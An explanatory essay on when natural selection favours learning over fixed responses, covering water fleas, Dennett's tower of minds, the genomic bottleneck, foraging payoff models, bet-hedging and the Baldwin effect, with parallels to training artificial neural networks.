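# Learning where evolution leaves a design unfixed, and how well learned behaviour holds in new environments

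## What does it mean for evolution to leave a design partly unfixed?

Natural selection can build a response into an organism, or it can build in the ability to learn one. A spider is ready to hunt at birth, for example, while a fruit-eating animal has to learn where fruit grows. Biologists study when selection produces each kind of design, what the drawbacks of learning are, and how well animals that learn cope with conditions their ancestors never met. Machine learning researchers ask similar questions about artificial agents, because training can also produce either a fixed rule or a system that keeps adjusting. Selection has no plan, so saying that evolution "leaves" part of a design open means only that adjustable organisms left more descendants than rigid ones did.

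An organism's genotype is the set of genes it inherits, and its phenotype is the body and behaviour it has. A fixed response is inherited behaviour that does not change with the individual's experience. Closely related species of deer mice, for example, dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Pups reared by foster mothers of another species grow up to dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig (Zador, 2019, *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*).

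Phenotypic plasticity is the capacity of one genotype to produce different traits or behaviour in different environments. In its simpler form, cued plasticity, an inherited rule links a given cue to a given response, with no check on whether the response worked. Several species of the water flea *Daphnia*, a small freshwater crustacean, grow a helmet or crest when they detect a predator. Weiss, Leimann and Tollrian (2015), in *Predator-induced defences in Daphnia longicephala*, exposed young water fleas to the chemicals that a predatory bug, the backswimmer, releases into the water. Animals exposed in their third juvenile stage had crests by the fifth. When the researchers covered the animals' first antennae with glue, no crest had appeared by the fifth stage, although the chemicals were still in the water. Glue on the tip of the snout did not prevent crests from growing. The animals with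 covered antennae shed the glue at their next moult and had crests in the sixth stage. A crest has drawbacks, so a water flea benefits from not growing one in safe water. But its growth depends on the chemical signal, not on whether the crest protects the animal from backswimmers.

Learning is plasticity in which experience, usually feedback on results, changes later behaviour. Bees trained to choose the larger of two objects will choose the larger of a new pair, even when the smaller one looks more like the object they chose before. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, cites this result as a sign of how much a brain of one cubic millimetre can do.

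### Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures

The philosopher Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, sorted these designs by imagining a tower with a different kind of creature on each floor. On the ground floor are "Darwinian" creatures. Mutation and recombination generate a variety of them, the environment tests them, and the best designs survive, but each individual's design is complete at birth. One floor up are "Skinnerian" creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Events during their lives can adjust parts of their design. They try one action after another until one works, then repeat it.

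Adjustable parts are of little use on their own. Dennett points out that a creature able to vary its behaviour, but with no way of favouring the better variants, would do no better than its hard-wired cousins. The Skinnerian creature also needs what he calls wired-in "reinforcers", inherited settings that make certain outcomes count as success. (Higher floors house "Popperian" creatures, which test actions in an inner model before risking them, and "Gregorian" ones, which borrow tools and words from others.)

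The water flea does not fit neatly into this scheme, because its design is incomplete at birth but reinforcement does not shape its crest. Dennett would probably not object, since in *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018) he calls his creatures "just cartoons or caricatures of actual kinds of minds".

Godfrey-Smith's more serious complaint is that a tower suggests a historical sequence. He compared the floors with a survey of the kinds of learning found in different invertebrates. Between Dennett's lowest two floors he added "Humean" creatures, which learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food, but do not track whether their own actions brought rewards. This ability is extremely common, and even the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, with 302 neurons, has it. Learning from the consequences of one's actions is less widespread. Researchers have reported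 it in bees, crabs and crickets, but not in spiders or wasps, and this uneven distribution suggests that it evolved several times. It is also harder to build, because simple association needs only a connection that strengthens when two neurons fire together, whereas learning from consequences needs some mechanism that registers an outcome and feeds it back into later behaviour.

On this evidence, the bottom of the tower survives as a nesting, in which every Skinnerian animal is also Humean and Darwinian, but the higher levels form a network. Octopuses may imitate others and map their surroundings while making little use of abstraction, whereas bees do all three but seem to lack any rich notion of cause. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that this evidence is weak where he provisionally assumes that a species lacks an ability because no one has reported it. His Humean and Skinnerian creatures are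 also hard to tell apart in practice. Nematodes, for example, learn to avoid food that has made them sick, which fits either description. Still, his criticism implies that "Skinnerian" names a mechanism a lineage may or may not acquire, so the useful question about a species is why a particular piece of its behaviour stays open to learning, not how high it has climbed up the tower.

### A changing environment and a small genome

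Two quite separate explanations are on offer, and writers often run them together.

One reason for evolution to leave a design partly unfixed is that environments change. Dennett describes a fixed design as a bet that the environment will be as the design requires. Where the environment reliably is, learning is a handicap. Zador imagines a species that performs at 98% of its mature level from birth and a rival that starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If both reach the same mature level, the first species wins, because more of its young survive the month and its generations are shorter. The learner can win only by reaching a higher mature level, which it may do where the environment changes too fast for any inherited behaviour to stay suitable. For example, a fruit-eater can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but not a map of the local groves. Learning where the groves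 are helps only if they stay put for a good part of the animal's life.

The other explanation is that the genome is too small to specify everything, and this one comes with arithmetic. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four bases, which is 2 bits of information, so the capacity is

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits,

or about three quarters of a gigabyte. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons (100 trillion of them). At a single bit per synapse, a list of the connections would already need some 17,000 times the genome's capacity. And a single bit is too little, because the list must identify the neuron at which each connection ends. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The list then comes to

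10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

about 600,000 times what the genome could hold if every base in it served the brain. Zador calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck".

The calculation measures a list of connections, but a genome can contain rules for wiring instead. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" takes one line and specifies a grid of any size. The calculation therefore does not show that learning must fill the gap. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) argues that it must, and predicts that organisms under tighter genomic limits will show more plasticity after birth. Zador's essay argues nearly the reverse, that most animal behaviour is innate.

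A grid does little, so the argument also needs evidence that compact rules can produce useful behaviour. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this in artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. They took a network with 636,010 adjustable numbers that learns to read handwritten digits, and trained a second network, with 1,973 such numbers, to act as its genome. Given the labels of any two units in the large network, the second network gives the strength of the connection between them. A large network built this way read 94% of new digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained one. With 1,038-fold compression, the figure was 79%. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*,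 used rules modelled on the way genes mark neurons as suitable partners, and got above 80% on the same task with roughly 4,000-fold compression.

Reading digits is an easy task, and 4,000 is far below 600,000. But Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest sufficient set of rules grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger brains should allow far greater compression. Nobody has shown whether that would be enough for a human brain.

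Zebrafish also provide direct evidence that a working visual circuit can assemble itself without experience and with almost no nervous activity. In *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024) kept larvae, for the four days in which the nervous system forms, in an anaesthetic that blocks nerve impulses. After the drug washed out, the larvae turned to follow moving stripes with 75–90% accuracy. Normal larvae manage about 97%, and the treated fish swam less than half as often, so the treatment did some harm.

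The nematode also counts against the bottleneck argument, because it learns even though its genome has ample room to specify its wiring. The genome holds about 2 × 10⁸ bits, while a complete table of which of the worm's 302 neurons connect to which needs only 302², or about 9 × 10⁴ bits. The genome could hold that table about two thousand times over, so a shortage of genome space was not what made learning useful in that lineage. Genome size is also not fixed across species. According to Zador, the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of the human one.

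Chance, rather than experience, may determine a connection that the genome does not specify. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) counts developmental noise and random variation in gene activity among the things that shape a brain. So the genomic bottleneck rules out an inherited wiring list for a large brain, but it doesn't establish how much of the animal's behaviour has to be learned. The changing environment explains that better, because an animal cannot inherit the position of a grove that did not exist in its ancestors' time, however well its genome compresses information.

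### What stays fixed in a learner

Even a very flexible animal inherits the mechanisms that let it learn. Dennett's reinforcers are the clearest example. A rat can learn from experience which lever brings food, but only because food is already rewarding to it. If the inherited reinforcers favoured actions that harm the animal, learning would make it repeat those actions more often.

Inheritance also influences what an animal notices and how fast its behaviour changes. In the Garcia effect, a single illness after eating is enough to make a rat avoid the smell or taste of that food from then on. The same rat needs many repetitions to learn other things. Dennett places the effect at the easy extreme of a continuum from hard-to-learn to easy-to-learn regularities. He adds that the speed has a drawback, because a rat that relies so heavily on smell is easy to trick.

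Sometimes evolution fixes the tendency to learn something and leaves the content to experience. Rats have "place cells", neurons that each become active when the animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. A map made of such cells emerges the first time a young rat explores outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate. The map itself depends on where the rat is, and new place fields form whenever it enters a new environment. Similarly, monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces when they first see them, but each monkey must learn which face belongs to whom. Evolution still builds assumptions about the environment into a learner, but they are less about particular answers and more about what success looks like and where to look for it.

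### The parallel with machines

Training an artificial neural network sets its weights, the numbers that determine the strength of each connection. The weights usually stay fixed afterwards, and any further adaptation happens during use, as when a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its input (in-context learning). Training can be compared to evolution, and use to an animal's lifetime. Zador describes animals as having an outer loop of evolution, which runs over generations, and an inner loop of learning, which runs within one life. Engineers can build this division into a system deliberately. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) uses a "reservoir", a network whose internal connections stay fixed while a simple output layer is trained on its activity.

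The parallel is inexact. Training has to supply both what evolution gives an animal and what the animal learns for itself, so Zador suggests that supervised learning, the standard method of training on labelled examples, could about as accurately be called "supervised evolution". "Lifetime" and "experience" have no settled meaning for a network. Engineers can also copy all of a trained network's weights into a successor, whereas an animal passes on only a genome.

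Training and selection also search differently. Training usually computes which small change to each weight would reduce a chosen measure of error, whereas selection makes no such calculation and acts through differences in the number of offspring. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their method departs from biology because what a network learns in one round directly rewrites the "genome" for the next. They liken the result to the Baldwin effect, in which learning changes what selection favours.

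### Three senses of "not anticipated"

People often recommend learning for coping with what a designer, or evolution, did not anticipate. That description covers three situations worth distinguishing, because success in one is poor evidence of success in the others.

The mildest kind of novelty is a new case from a familiar range. Shuvaev and colleagues tested their networks on images not used in training, but these showed the same ten digits in the same format. A fixed rule can do well here, as the networks' 94% accuracy shows.

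Conditions outside the range are harder to handle. The same researchers trained a simulated cheetah to run and then raised gravity by 50%. Even the cheetah built from compact rules ran badly at first and needed several hundred further attempts to improve. A cheetah that started from a full copy of the trained weights took much longer. Networks trained without compression had often learned odd gaits, such as sliding along on their backs, which earned reward under normal gravity but worked badly under higher gravity.

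In the remaining situation the cues are familiar and the payoffs that go with them have changed. Dennett reports an experiment in which the zoologist Wilsson played recordings of running water to beavers through loudspeakers, and the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. The sound was well within the range that beavers had always heard. It had merely stopped indicating a leak. (Real changes can mix the situations. When Shuvaev and colleagues moved a digit-reading network to pictures of clothing, both the images and their labels were new, and it learned somewhat more slowly than a network that started from random weights.)

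A change in payoff can't be detected from the cue alone. Feedback on results can reveal it, which is the usual argument for learning, but only if the feedback still tracks what matters. According to Dennett, beavers hate the sound of running water and will try anything to stop it. If the mud muffled the loudspeaker playing that sound, a beaver that learned from results would have learned to use mud on it again.

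## When does selection favour learning over a fixed response?

Selection favours learning only if better choices later in life make up for early mistakes and any other disadvantages of learning. A small model shows what this depends on.

Suppose an animal chooses between two foods T times in its life. In any one lifetime one food is good and the other is useless, so a right choice pays 1 and a wrong choice pays 0. An animal with a fixed response always takes the food its genes specify. If that food is the good one in a share p of lifetimes, the animal earns on average

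pT.

A learner begins by sampling the foods at random n times, and half of these choices are right. It then settles on the food that seems better. It can misjudge, because the benefit of a meal is not always obvious, so each of its remaining T − n choices is right with probability q. Learning also has a cost c, in the same units as food. The learner therefore earns

n/2 + q(T − n) − c.

In a life of 20 choices, with n = 4, q = 0.9 and c = 1, the learner earns 2 + 14.4 − 1 = 15.4. An inherited choice that is right in 60% of lifetimes earns 12 on average, so selection favours learning. If the inherited choice is right in 90% of lifetimes, it earns 18 and selection favours it instead. The two designs do equally well when the inherited choice is right in 77% of lifetimes (p = 0.77).

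In a life of only six choices, the same learner earns 2 + 1.8 − 1 = 2.8. The inherited choice earns 3.6 at p = 0.6, and even tossing a coin every time would earn 3. Rearranging the two formulas shows how long a life has to be. The learner wins when

(q − p)T > n(q − ½) + c.

The left side is the learner's advantage in accuracy, added up over a lifetime. The right side is the price of learning, which is 2.6 units in this example. At p = 0.6 the learner needs at least nine choices to recover that price, and at p = 0.8 it needs more than 26. At p = 0.9 no life is long enough, because the inherited choice is already as accurate as anything the animal could learn. (Lange and Sprekeler found a similar dependence on lifespan in artificial agents that chose between slot machines.)

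### Change between lifetimes, regularity within them

In 1991 the biologist David Stephens pointed out that the timing of change matters to the evolution of learning, which people often describe as an adaptation to change. Change between lifetimes lowers p and makes a fixed response less useful, while change within a lifetime lowers q and makes learning less useful. Under any pattern of change, learning can exploit only regularities within the animal's own life.

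If the environment flips so often that early experience is no guide to later choices, q falls to 0.5. The learner with 20 choices then earns 2 + 8 − 1 = 9, less than the 10 it would earn by choosing at random. A single reversal can have the same effect. If the good and useless foods swap halfway through the 16 choices that follow sampling, a learner that keeps to its first conclusion is right 90% of the time before the swap and 10% after it, which again averages 50%.

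A learner that noticed each reversal and sampled again would do better, if the stable periods lasted longer than its sampling. It would earn 13.8 with a reversal every ten choices and 10.6 with one every five. With one every four, it would never finish sampling and would fall back to 9.

Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, report a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial, but warn that "change" means different things in different models. Two theorists can therefore disagree about whether change favours learning because one varied p and the other varied q.

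Stephens also showed that learning is most beneficial when the alternatives to it give similar payoffs. Here the alternatives are the two fixed choices. At p = 0.5, each yields 10 and the learner gets 5.4 more. At p = 0.6, the better one yields 12 and the learner gets only 3.4 more than that.

The similarity has to be in the foods' long-run averages. If the foods are nearly equal within each lifetime, it hardly matters which one the animal eats. Suppose a wrong choice yields 0.9 instead of 0. At p = 0.6, the learner then gets 18.6 and the fixed choice gets 19.2, so learning no longer does better.

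### Simulated foragers that evolve learning

The formula takes the learner's accuracy as given, but Kozielska and Weissing (2024) let it evolve in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*. They simulated populations of 1,000 foragers, each with a ten-node network that predicted a food item's quality from a cue such as its colour. One cue marked the best food, and quality declined as cues differed from it in either direction. Foragers lived for 500 time steps. They sampled one random item per step in the first part of life, then chose among five items at a time for the rest. Those that gathered more food left more offspring.

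While a forager was sampling, four connections in its network changed according to a simple rule:

change in a connection = L × (actual quality − predicted quality) × activity of the node feeding it.

Offspring inherited the starting connection strengths, the learning rate (L) and the length of the sampling period, with occasional mutations. They did not inherit what their parent had learned.

The best cue stayed the same during each lifetime but could change between generations, and the researchers varied how far and how often it moved. When it moved a long way every generation, foragers that could not learn did no better than chance, obtaining about 41% of the quality of the best item on offer. When the cue moved every generation and learning could evolve, the sampling period settled at a median of about 17 steps. Learning disappeared when the cue moved only slightly, and only once in 100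 generations. Mutation and selection could keep up with these shifts (adaptive tracking), so foragers without learning chose almost as well as learners and lost no time to sampling.

The researchers also cut the lifespan to 50 steps, so that each step of sampling used up 2% of a life. Learning then evolved less often, as the formula predicts.

Learning evolved less readily when only a narrow band of cues marked good food, even though the heavy penalty for mistakes might be expected to strengthen selection for learning. Kozielska and Weissing suggest that most of the items a forager sampled were worthless, and so revealed little about which cues marked good food.

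The simulations are better evidence about when selection keeps learning than about how learning begins. A network with random connections gained nothing from sampling, so selection could shorten the sampling period to zero before any useful learning had evolved. The researchers prevented this by fixing the sampling period at 20 steps for the first 10,000 generations. Learning can sometimes evolve despite this obstacle, since in some runs it vanished and later evolved again.

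Once learning was established, its duration and speed barely depended on how often or how much the environment changed. The foragers' inborn predictions stayed roughly the same over the generations, and each forager relied on sampling to find the current best cue. Earlier models linked the best way of learning to the rate of environmental change. Kozielska and Weissing think the difference may come from their more complex networks or from the particular task.

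### Many situations and a limited memory

Learning can evolve even when the environment is the same for every generation. Dridi and Lehmann (2016), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, reached this result with a model in which learners compete with animals that have cued plasticity, an inherited response for each of several stimuli. These animals are tougher competitors than those in most earlier models, which had a single inherited action.

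An animal in the model can meet N different stimuli during its life, and its memory has m slots, each holding a response to one stimulus. An innate slot always holds the correct response. A learning slot holds a response to a stimulus the animal met recently, and loses it if the stimulus does not soon return. Stimuli come in blocks of size B, such as the foods, competitors and predators at one feeding site. At each step, the animal moves to a newly drawn block with probability s.

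Start with animals whose slots are all innate, and suppose a mutant turns one slot over to learning. It gives up one perfect response. In exchange, it has some chance of remembering what to do about any of the stimuli for which it has no innate response. Learning spreads if

R × (N − m + 1) × (learned payoff − guessing payoff) > correct payoff − guessing payoff,

where R is the probability of meeting the same stimulus twice in a row:

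R = s/N + (1 − s)/B.

Suppose a correct response is worth 10, a learned one 5.5 and a guess 1, with 20 memory slots, blocks of 20 stimuli and a 5% chance of a new block at each step. The right side of the condition is then 9. With 40 stimuli in the environment, the left side is only 4.6, so learning fails. With 400 it is about 82, and learning spreads. But if all 400 belong to one large block, the same stimulus rarely comes up twice in a row, and the left side drops to 4.3. Learning therefore needs many different stimuli over a lifetime but few at any one time.

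The weak point is the assumption that each response must be inherited separately. One inherited tendency to flee from large approaching shapes could work against dozens of predators, and Shuvaev and colleagues' compressed networks show that compact rules can produce much useful behaviour. Counting stimuli therefore probably exaggerates how much an animal would have to inherit. Dridi and Lehmann's idea can still be tested, because they predict that learning ability should be greater in species that range widely, have sharper senses or live longer, since such animals encounter and distinguish more situations.

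According to *The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments* (2025), uncertainty about the environment can also cause the ability to undo earlier development to evolve, even if conditions never change during life. A young animal that does not know which kind of environment it is in may start developing in the wrong direction, and benefits from being able to reverse that development.

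### What learning costs

The single number c in the payoff model covers several drawbacks of learning. Kozielska and Weissing list the energy needed to grow and maintain brain tissue, the diversion of resources from other functions, and a higher risk of death from poor choices while learning. Their own simulation instead includes only the foraging time lost to sampling.

A wrong choice does little harm if it only means a missed meal, but individual learning can also be deadly, as Bullinaria (2018) notes in *Evolution of Learning Strategies in Changing Environments*. Suppose each wrong choice during sampling carries a one-in-twenty chance of death. The learner with 20 choices then loses, on average, about 1.4 of the 14.4 units it would have gained after sampling. If the chance is one in two, it loses nearly 10. Selection can therefore favour an inherited aversion to snakes even where many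 of the snakes are harmless.

Upkeep differs from error because an animal must maintain neural tissue whether or not it ever has anything to learn. Modellers often assume that maintaining any kind of plasticity reduces fitness. However, *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* (2019) points out that empirical studies have found no such reduction for the vast majority of traits they examined. That result doesn't settle the matter for learning, whose drawbacks biologists have measured directly in fruit flies.

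Learning can also make behaviour worse. In *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior*, Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009) simulated animals searching for food in patches that ran down as they fed. Some judged each patch by how quickly they found food there, while others left every patch after a fixed time. When food came in rare, large items, the animals that judged patches did worse, because a long wait was often due to bad luck rather than a poor patch.

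An arctic fox may benefit from learning about one food source but not another. In early spring it may come across a dead reindeer, but finding one carcass does little to help it predict where the next reindeer will die. Learning about carcasses would take time and might send the fox to the wrong places. A few months later the fox hunts eggs and chicks on a cliff, and it finds them often enough to learn which parts of the cliff are easiest to hunt.

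### Why an average can mislead

The payoff model compares average earnings. Over many generations a plain average can pick the wrong winner, because reproduction multiplies. Imagine two genotypes in a place where wet and dry years alternate, with one generation a year. The first leaves 3 offspring per individual in a wet year and 0.2 in a dry one, an average of 1.6. The other leaves 1.2 in either kind of year. Starting from 100 individuals each, after one wet and one dry year their numbers are

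100 × 3 × 0.2 = 60 and 100 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 144.

The genotype with the lower average has outcompeted the other. The geometric mean, which for two generations is the square root of the product of the two values, predicts this outcome. It is 0.77 for the first genotype, whose numbers are shrinking, and 1.2 for the other. One disastrous year lowers a geometric mean much more than an equally unusual good year raises it, and a year with no offspring ends the lineage.

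The geometric mean applies when good and bad conditions affect the whole population together. If some individuals have a good year while others of the same genotype have a bad one, these differences average out within the generation, and the arithmetic mean applies instead. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (2008) sets out this distinction.

Learning has an extra advantage when the same food is good for everyone in a given generation, because it protects a lineage from generations in which all its members are wrong at once. If the animal with 20 choices also gets 10 units of other food whatever it does, the fixed response gets 30 in a generation that suits it and 10 in one that does not. Individual learners' results vary with their sampling, but a large group of them averages 25.4 in every generation. At p = 0.8 the fixed response has the higher arithmetic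 mean, 26, but its geometric mean is only 24.1. If offspring are proportional to food, the learners therefore outgrow the fixed response in the long run. Under these conditions, the break-even value of p rises from 0.77 to about 0.85.

Even the geometric mean does not always predict which genotype will take over. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (2025) supports an earlier finding that, in a population of about 100, the genotype with the slightly lower geometric mean can have the better chance. This happened when the two means differed by only about 0.01, so it matters for small populations in which the genotypes have nearly equal geometric means.

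### Bet-hedging

Like learning, bet-hedging can protect a genotype against bad years. It reduces the variation in the genotype's success without requiring the organism to learn anything about its environment. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, explain that such strategies can spread in environments that vary unpredictably.

In conservative bet-hedging, every individual uses a low-risk strategy, like the genotype that left 1.2 offspring every year. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) describes this as raising geometric mean fitness while lowering the arithmetic mean.

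In diversifying bet-hedging, one genotype produces several kinds of offspring. Suppose half are suited to wet years and leave 3 offspring in them and 0.2 in dry years, while the other half do the reverse. The genotype averages 1.6 every year, so 100 individuals become 256 after one wet year and one dry year. Either kind on its own would have shrunk to 60. *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* (2024) explains that rain in dry regions is often sporadic, so wet soil today is a poor sign of how much water a seedling will have later. Genetically identical seeds that germinate at different times spread this risk.

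Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, worked out when selection favours bet-hedging over its rivals. Their simulated animals lived for five time steps and did best when their insulation matched the temperature, which rose and fell as

E = sin(2πt / LR).

Here t is time, L is the lifespan and R is the number of generations in one full cycle. The animals received a cue before each change, and the researchers varied how closely it matched the coming temperature. Genes determined whether an animal used the cue, and whether it could adjust its insulation once in early life or repeatedly. One genotype could also produce two different types. Each population evolved for 50,000 generations.

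When cues were good and temperatures changed quickly, the animals evolved to adjust their insulation throughout life. With somewhat slower cycles, they adjusted it only during development, because later corrections no longer improved fitness enough to outweigh the fitness lost in making them. When cues were poor and change was slow, the animals ignored the cues, and the population's insulation evolved over the generations to follow the temperature (adaptive tracking). Bet-hedging evolved where cues were poor and change was too fast for tracking. If each animal lived through the whole cycle, all of them evolved medium insulation. If each lived through only part of it, one genotype produced both heavily and lightly insulated offspring. When plasticity carried a larger fitness penalty, cues had to be more reliable before it evolved.

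The boundaries between these outcomes can be abrupt. In one set of runs with a full cycle in each generation, the researchers lowered the predictability of the environment from 0.3 to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. Animals that had relied on their cues did badly at once, and most populations died out before the necessary mutations appeared. *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes* (2022), a later simulation with a similar design, found a similar limit for plasticity. Some form of plasticity consistently evolved when predictability was at least 0.3 and a cycle took fewer than 100 generations.

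These results do not carry over directly to learning, because the animals' plasticity depends on a cue, as the water flea's crest does. A learner needs conditions to last long enough for it to try something, see the result and use what it has discovered, but it does not need a cue that predicts future conditions. Kozielska and Weissing's foragers did well in an environment that changed unpredictably every generation, because it then stayed the same for the rest of their lives. If the environment changed as unpredictably at every step, an animal would have nothing to learn, and bet-hedging would serve it better.

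### Which kinds of instability favour learning?

Eliassen and colleagues' foraging model complicates the common claim that instability favours learning, because instability also made learning less effective. Learning worked best where conditions changed little or not at all over time, patches differed little and luck played little part in finding food, but an animal often hardly needs to learn in such environments. Its advantage over a fixed rule was greatest where conditions changed over time and patches differed, because the fixed rule did badly there.

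Selection is most likely to favour learning where an inherited response would often be wrong but an individual's own experience is still a good guide. The table applies this to the patterns of change discussed above, assuming that individuals can spare the time and energy to learn and can survive their early mistakes.

| Pattern of change | Likely winner |
|---|---|
| None, or slow drift over many generations | A fixed response, which mutation and selection keep up to date |
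| Large changes between lifetimes, stable conditions within each | Learning, if life is long enough to repay the sampling |
| Changes within a lifetime that a reliable cue announces | Cued plasticity |
| Changes within a lifetime with no reliable cue, but with long stable stretches | Learning that gives way to new experience |
| Changes within a lifetime with no reliable cue and no long stable stretches | Bet-hedging |
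| No change between generations, but a great many situations that recur in small groups | Learning, if inherited rules cannot cover them all |

In the fourth case, how quickly a learner should discard old experience depends on whether conditions vary over time or between patches. Eliassen and colleagues found that foragers did best with a short memory when conditions changed over time and each patch gave accurate information. When patches differed greatly, foragers did better to update slowly, because one unusually rich or poor patch could mislead them about the whole habitat.

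The same environment can also fall into different rows for different species. If the best flowers in a meadow change every two months, a bee that forages for a few weeks can learn which are best once and use that for the rest of its life. A hummingbird that lives for several years has to keep replacing what it has learned. An insect that feeds for a single day may do best with an inherited preference, even if that preference is often wrong.

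## Can learning guide evolution, and does evolution then fix what was learned?

Where conditions stay the same for many generations, a fixed response usually does better than learning. But selection can only spread a response that some animals already inherit, and a complicated one may be useless until it is nearly complete. In 1896 three scientists suggested that learning could solve this problem by helping animals survive, which gives their lineage time to evolve an inherited version of the learned behaviour. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson named the idea the Baldwin effect in 1953.

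### The proposal of 1896

The three were the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin, the American palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn and the English psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. According to Cattell's *Review of "A New Factor in Evolution" by James Mark Baldwin*, they discovered when Lloyd Morgan visited America that they had independently reached similar conclusions.

Biologists were then arguing about the inheritance of acquired characters. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck had held that changes an animal undergoes during its life pass to its offspring. August Weismann replied that the body contributes nothing to the substance of eggs and sperm, and that there was no good evidence that acquired changes reached them. Yet some lineages seemed to evolve in directions that matched how their ancestors had used their bodies.

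Lloyd Morgan, in *On Modification and Variation* (1896), explained how an acquired trait could become hereditary without Lamarck's mechanism. Suppose conditions change quickly, and animals survive only if exercise strengthens a certain bone. Their young do not inherit the added strength, but some are born with a slightly stronger bone and can strengthen it further through exercise. If the new conditions last for many generations, selection gradually makes the extra strength hereditary. Lloyd Morgan compared hereditary variations to pendulums whose swings selection normally damps. In this example, exercise keeps the animals alive while variation in the bone's strength is no longer damped.

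Baldwin, in *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896), applied the same reasoning to instincts. Part of an instinct may be useless alone, but selection can favour it if the animal's intelligence supplies the rest. He imagined a species in which the young must learn to grasp with the thumb opposite the fingers or die. As long as they learn it, the species can survive however long the instinct takes to evolve.

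Lamarck thought that practice changes what the young inherit. Baldwin and Lloyd Morgan's account requires only that practice affect which animals reproduce. On their account, if no hereditary variation in the right direction arises, every generation has to learn the behaviour just as the first did.

*Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* criticizes the term "Baldwin effect", partly because it covers more than one effect. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, divide the process into two steps. In the first, plasticity helps a population establish itself. In the second, which does not always follow, selection makes the trait hereditary.

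### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an extreme case because they knew of no earlier calculation of how large the effect might be. Their imaginary animal has a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. The network is useful only if all 20 are set correctly. Each gene either sets its connection, rightly or wrongly, or leaves it open for the animal to set by learning. The animal learns by trying random settings of all the open connections at once, and stops when the network works.

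If every gene were simply right or wrong, with even odds, a random genome would have all 20 right with probability

1/2²⁰ = 1/1,048,576.

A genome with 19 right genes would earn no more than one with none, so selection would have nothing to build on.

Now suppose ten of the genes are open. The probability that the other ten are all correct is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If they are, the animal has 1,024 combinations of switches to search, and 1,000 random guesses will find the right one about 62% of the time.

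The actual starting population was more varied. Harvey (1993) reports in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks* that it had 1,000 animals, each allowed up to 1,000 guesses, and that each gene began as right, wrong or open with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. The probability that a genome had no wrong genes was therefore 0.75²⁰, or about 1 in 315, so about three animals in the first generation would have had none. Most of these had more than ten open genes, and an animal with 13 had about a one in nine chance of finding the right combination. Across the whole mixture of genomes, a random population of this size would produce an animal that found it about every other generation.

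One success is enough to start selection, because early success pays well. An animal that finds the combination on guess i has fitness

1 + 19 × (1,000 − i)/1,000.

An animal that succeeds on guess 400 has a fitness of 12.4, and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, so the first is 12.4 times as likely to become a parent. Each offspring takes the first part of its genome from one parent and the rest from the other, and inherits none of the switch settings that either parent found.

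In Harvey's own runs, highly successful animals typically emerged between generations 5 and 15, and their genes then spread very quickly. According to *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), the wrong genes were gone by about generation 20 in the original simulation.

The model assumes that an animal knows when to stop guessing. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that this ability to recognise success must evolve before the Baldwin effect can begin. This ability plays the same role as Dennett's inherited reinforcers.

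### Why some genes stayed open

Once the wrong genes had disappeared, about 55% of the genes were right and 45% were still left open to learning, so the average animal was still learning about nine of its 20 connections.

Hinton and Nowlan's explanation is that a few open genes do little harm, because learning almost eliminates their effect on fitness. An animal with five open genes needs 32 guesses on average, so its expected fitness is 19.39, only 3% below the maximum of 20. With one open gene, the shortfall is 0.2%.

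Harvey showed that chance also matters. Within about ten generations of the first winner, half or more of the population's genes typically descended from that one animal. These included whichever genes it happened to have left open, which spread along with the rest (hitch-hiking). After that, the proportions of each gene's versions changed at random (genetic drift). The model has no mutation, so if every animal has the open version of a gene, the right version is lost for good. This had happened to at least one gene in 19 of his 20 runs by generation 500.

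However, Harvey could not reproduce the 45% figure. His runs usually ended with 5–20% of genes open, and an earlier re-run by Richard Belew levelled off at about 30%. Harvey points out that the original graph was hand-drawn and may have been only a rough indication.

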